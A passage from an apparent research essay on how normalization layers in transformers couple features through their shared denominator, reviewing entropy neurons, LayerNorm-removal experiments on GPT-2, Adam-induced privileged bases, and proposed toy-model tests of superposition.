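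The coupling may be weak in trained models. Heimersheim cites earlier work in which the standard deviation of the residual stream varied little between inputs, except at the first token and at end-of-text markers. If so, the denominator is nearly constant for most tokens. *Observable Propagation* (2023) found large differences in vector length between layers, but fixed weights can compensate for those.

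A measurement by Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, suggests that the coupling is not negligible. For each attention head in GPT-2 small, they measured how much removing the head's output from the final vector changed the correct next token's score. They then estimated the same effect with the final LayerNorm's denominator held fixed. The two results differed by 49% of the average effect. Some of that difference may be an equal shift in all tokens' scores, which the final softmax would ignore.

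Some neurons appear to work mainly through the denominator. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", which have large output weights but hardly affect any token's score directly, because they write into directions that the final weight matrix maps almost to zero. Their output lengthens the vector, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the scores shrink. This makes the model less confident without changing which token scores highest. When Stolfo and colleagues held the denominator fixed, six such neurons in GPT-2 small lost much of their effect, while 100 randomly chosen neurons showed no significant difference. They also found entropy neurons in other models, including Llama 2 7B, which uses RMSNorm. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports a neuron that instead makes the denominator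 smaller. These results concern the normalization before the output, but the same division happens before every attention and MLP layer.

Researchers who study a feature from the weights alone have to ignore this coupling. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) normalizes each feature direction by itself, which it acknowledges is an approximation because the real denominator depends on everything else in the stream. Its main findings for Gemma 2 9B were the same with this normalization as with none, but it didn't compare either with the denominators that occur on real text.

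### Removing normalization from trained models

If models relied heavily on recalculating the denominator for each token, replacing it with a constant should do lasting damage. Heimersheim tried this with GPT-2 small. Replacing all the denominators at once broke the model beyond repair, but replacing them one at a time, with further training in between, worked. The final loss on web text was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training and kept its LayerNorms. On a second collection of text the gap was 0.05, which he roughly equates with shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

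Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The models without LayerNorm had losses 0.014 to 0.067 nats higher on web text, and longer training didn't close the gap. The loss jumped most when they removed the LayerNorms before the MLP layers. That might mean that MLP layers depend most on normalization, but the researchers also removed those LayerNorms first, so the order could explain it.

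In these experiments, the models mostly learned to work without normalization after training. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) removed it during pre-training, from models with SwiGLU layers and RMSNorm. They gradually replaced RMSNorm with a fixed scaling everywhere except before the output. Without RMSNorm there, training could lower the loss just by lengthening the final vector. Models with 1 to 30 million parameters, trained on children's stories, ended with losses 0.7 to 1.5% higher than with ordinary RMSNorm. The largest model's loss was 1.286, compared with 1.277 with RMSNorm.

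So small and mid-sized models can do nearly as well without a separate denominator for each token. But the experiments remove only the adjustment to individual inputs. Dividing by a constant preserves the average scale, which keeps each threshold in its usual position and each gate at its usual sharpness. In the four-feature example, a constant divisor of 2.28 gives exactly the same result as normalization when four features are active. With 16 active, the readout for an inactive feature is 0.70 with the constant divisor, compared with 0.25 with normalization.

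The models could also adapt to the removal of LayerNorm. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector for the first token normally grows to a length of about 3,600, far longer than those for other tokens. Without LayerNorm, its length stayed between about 300 and 500. Baroni and colleagues had added a training penalty for uneven lengths, but they saw the same change without the penalty. The weights apparently adjusted to keep the scale steady, partly replacing LayerNorm.

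The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm were overconfident, however, and the entropy neurons that Baroni and colleagues tested in GPT-2 Medium no longer had any effect. None of the removal studies measured interference between features, so a model might have kept its performance by filtering interference in another way or by rearranging its features. Kanavalau and colleagues also leave open whether a fixed scaling works for the extreme activations of much larger models, where an adjustable denominator may matter more.

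### LayerNorm and the axes of the residual stream

Extreme activations often sit on particular coordinates, which is odd because the residual stream should have no special axes. LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause, since subtracting the mean singles out one direction and the learned gain multiplies each coordinate separately. If LayerNorm pulled features towards the axes, it would affect how they overlap, regardless of how it changed the values read out for them.

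Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured residual stream activations in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had at least one value with magnitude above 6. They also used a more general measure, kurtosis, and found values far above 3. If features pointed in random directions, a vector's entries would look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3.

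They then replaced LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that had a single gain for all coordinates, so that it favoured no axes. The new model performed equally well, and its activations were about as uneven as before, or slightly more so, which means LayerNorm wasn't causing the unevenness.

Next they trained models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. The kurtosis in the stream fell to almost exactly 3 and performance didn't suffer. But when all layers shared the same rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates the layers computed in. This suggested that the cause was Adam, the training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinate axes. In a follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent had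 no special axes.

These experiments indicate that LayerNorm doesn't cause the residual stream to align with its axes, but they don't measure interference. Extreme coordinates can still affect other features by increasing the denominator used for normalization. If one of 1,280 coordinates is 20 times as large as the rest, RMSNorm makes the others 13% smaller than they would be if all coordinates were the same size. If 20 coordinates are that large, the others are 63% smaller.

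### A toy model with normalization

There seems to be no published toy model that compares superposition with and without a normalization layer. The original toy model by Elhage, Hume and colleagues has no such layer. Shi and colleagues describe later variants that change the loss, the distribution of the features or the activation function. The toy model in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) uses a bias and a ReLU to handle interference, and the paper describes no normalization.

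The vision experiments of Hollard and colleagues come closest to answering this question. When they replaced BatchNorm with LayerNorm in MobileNeXt, adding SoLU disrupted how the network organized its features much less. But they estimated those features from the channels of trained networks, and swapping one normalization for another doesn't show what happens without any.

A direct test could use synthetic features that are either present or absent. A matrix would compress them into a vector with fewer dimensions, and a layer of neurons would have to detect which features are present. One version would pass the vector to the layer unchanged, another would divide it by its own length, and a third would divide it by the average length over all inputs. Detecting presence is a fairer task than recovering exact strengths, because dividing a vector by its own length removes its overall scale.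 Experimenters would train each version from many random starts and count false detections and missed features separately.

One condition should use the same number of active features on every input, and another should vary the number widely. If the arithmetic above is right, the three versions should do about equally well when the number is constant, apart from differences in how easily they train. When it varies, dividing by the vector's own length should reduce false detections on inputs with many active features, though it may also make the network miss weak features that occur beside strong ones. If the network had ReLU neurons and no biases anywhere, the same weights would produce the same detections in all three versions, so any difference in the results would have to come from training.

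Researchers could measure the coupling that normalization creates between features in a trained model, at the points where MLP layers read the residual stream. They could add a vector orthogonal to a known feature and run the next MLP layer twice, once with the normalization denominator recomputed and once with it fixed at its value before the addition. They would then compare how strongly the neurons that read the feature respond in each run. If the added vector is also orthogonal to those neurons' input weights, any difference between the runs comes from the denominator alone.
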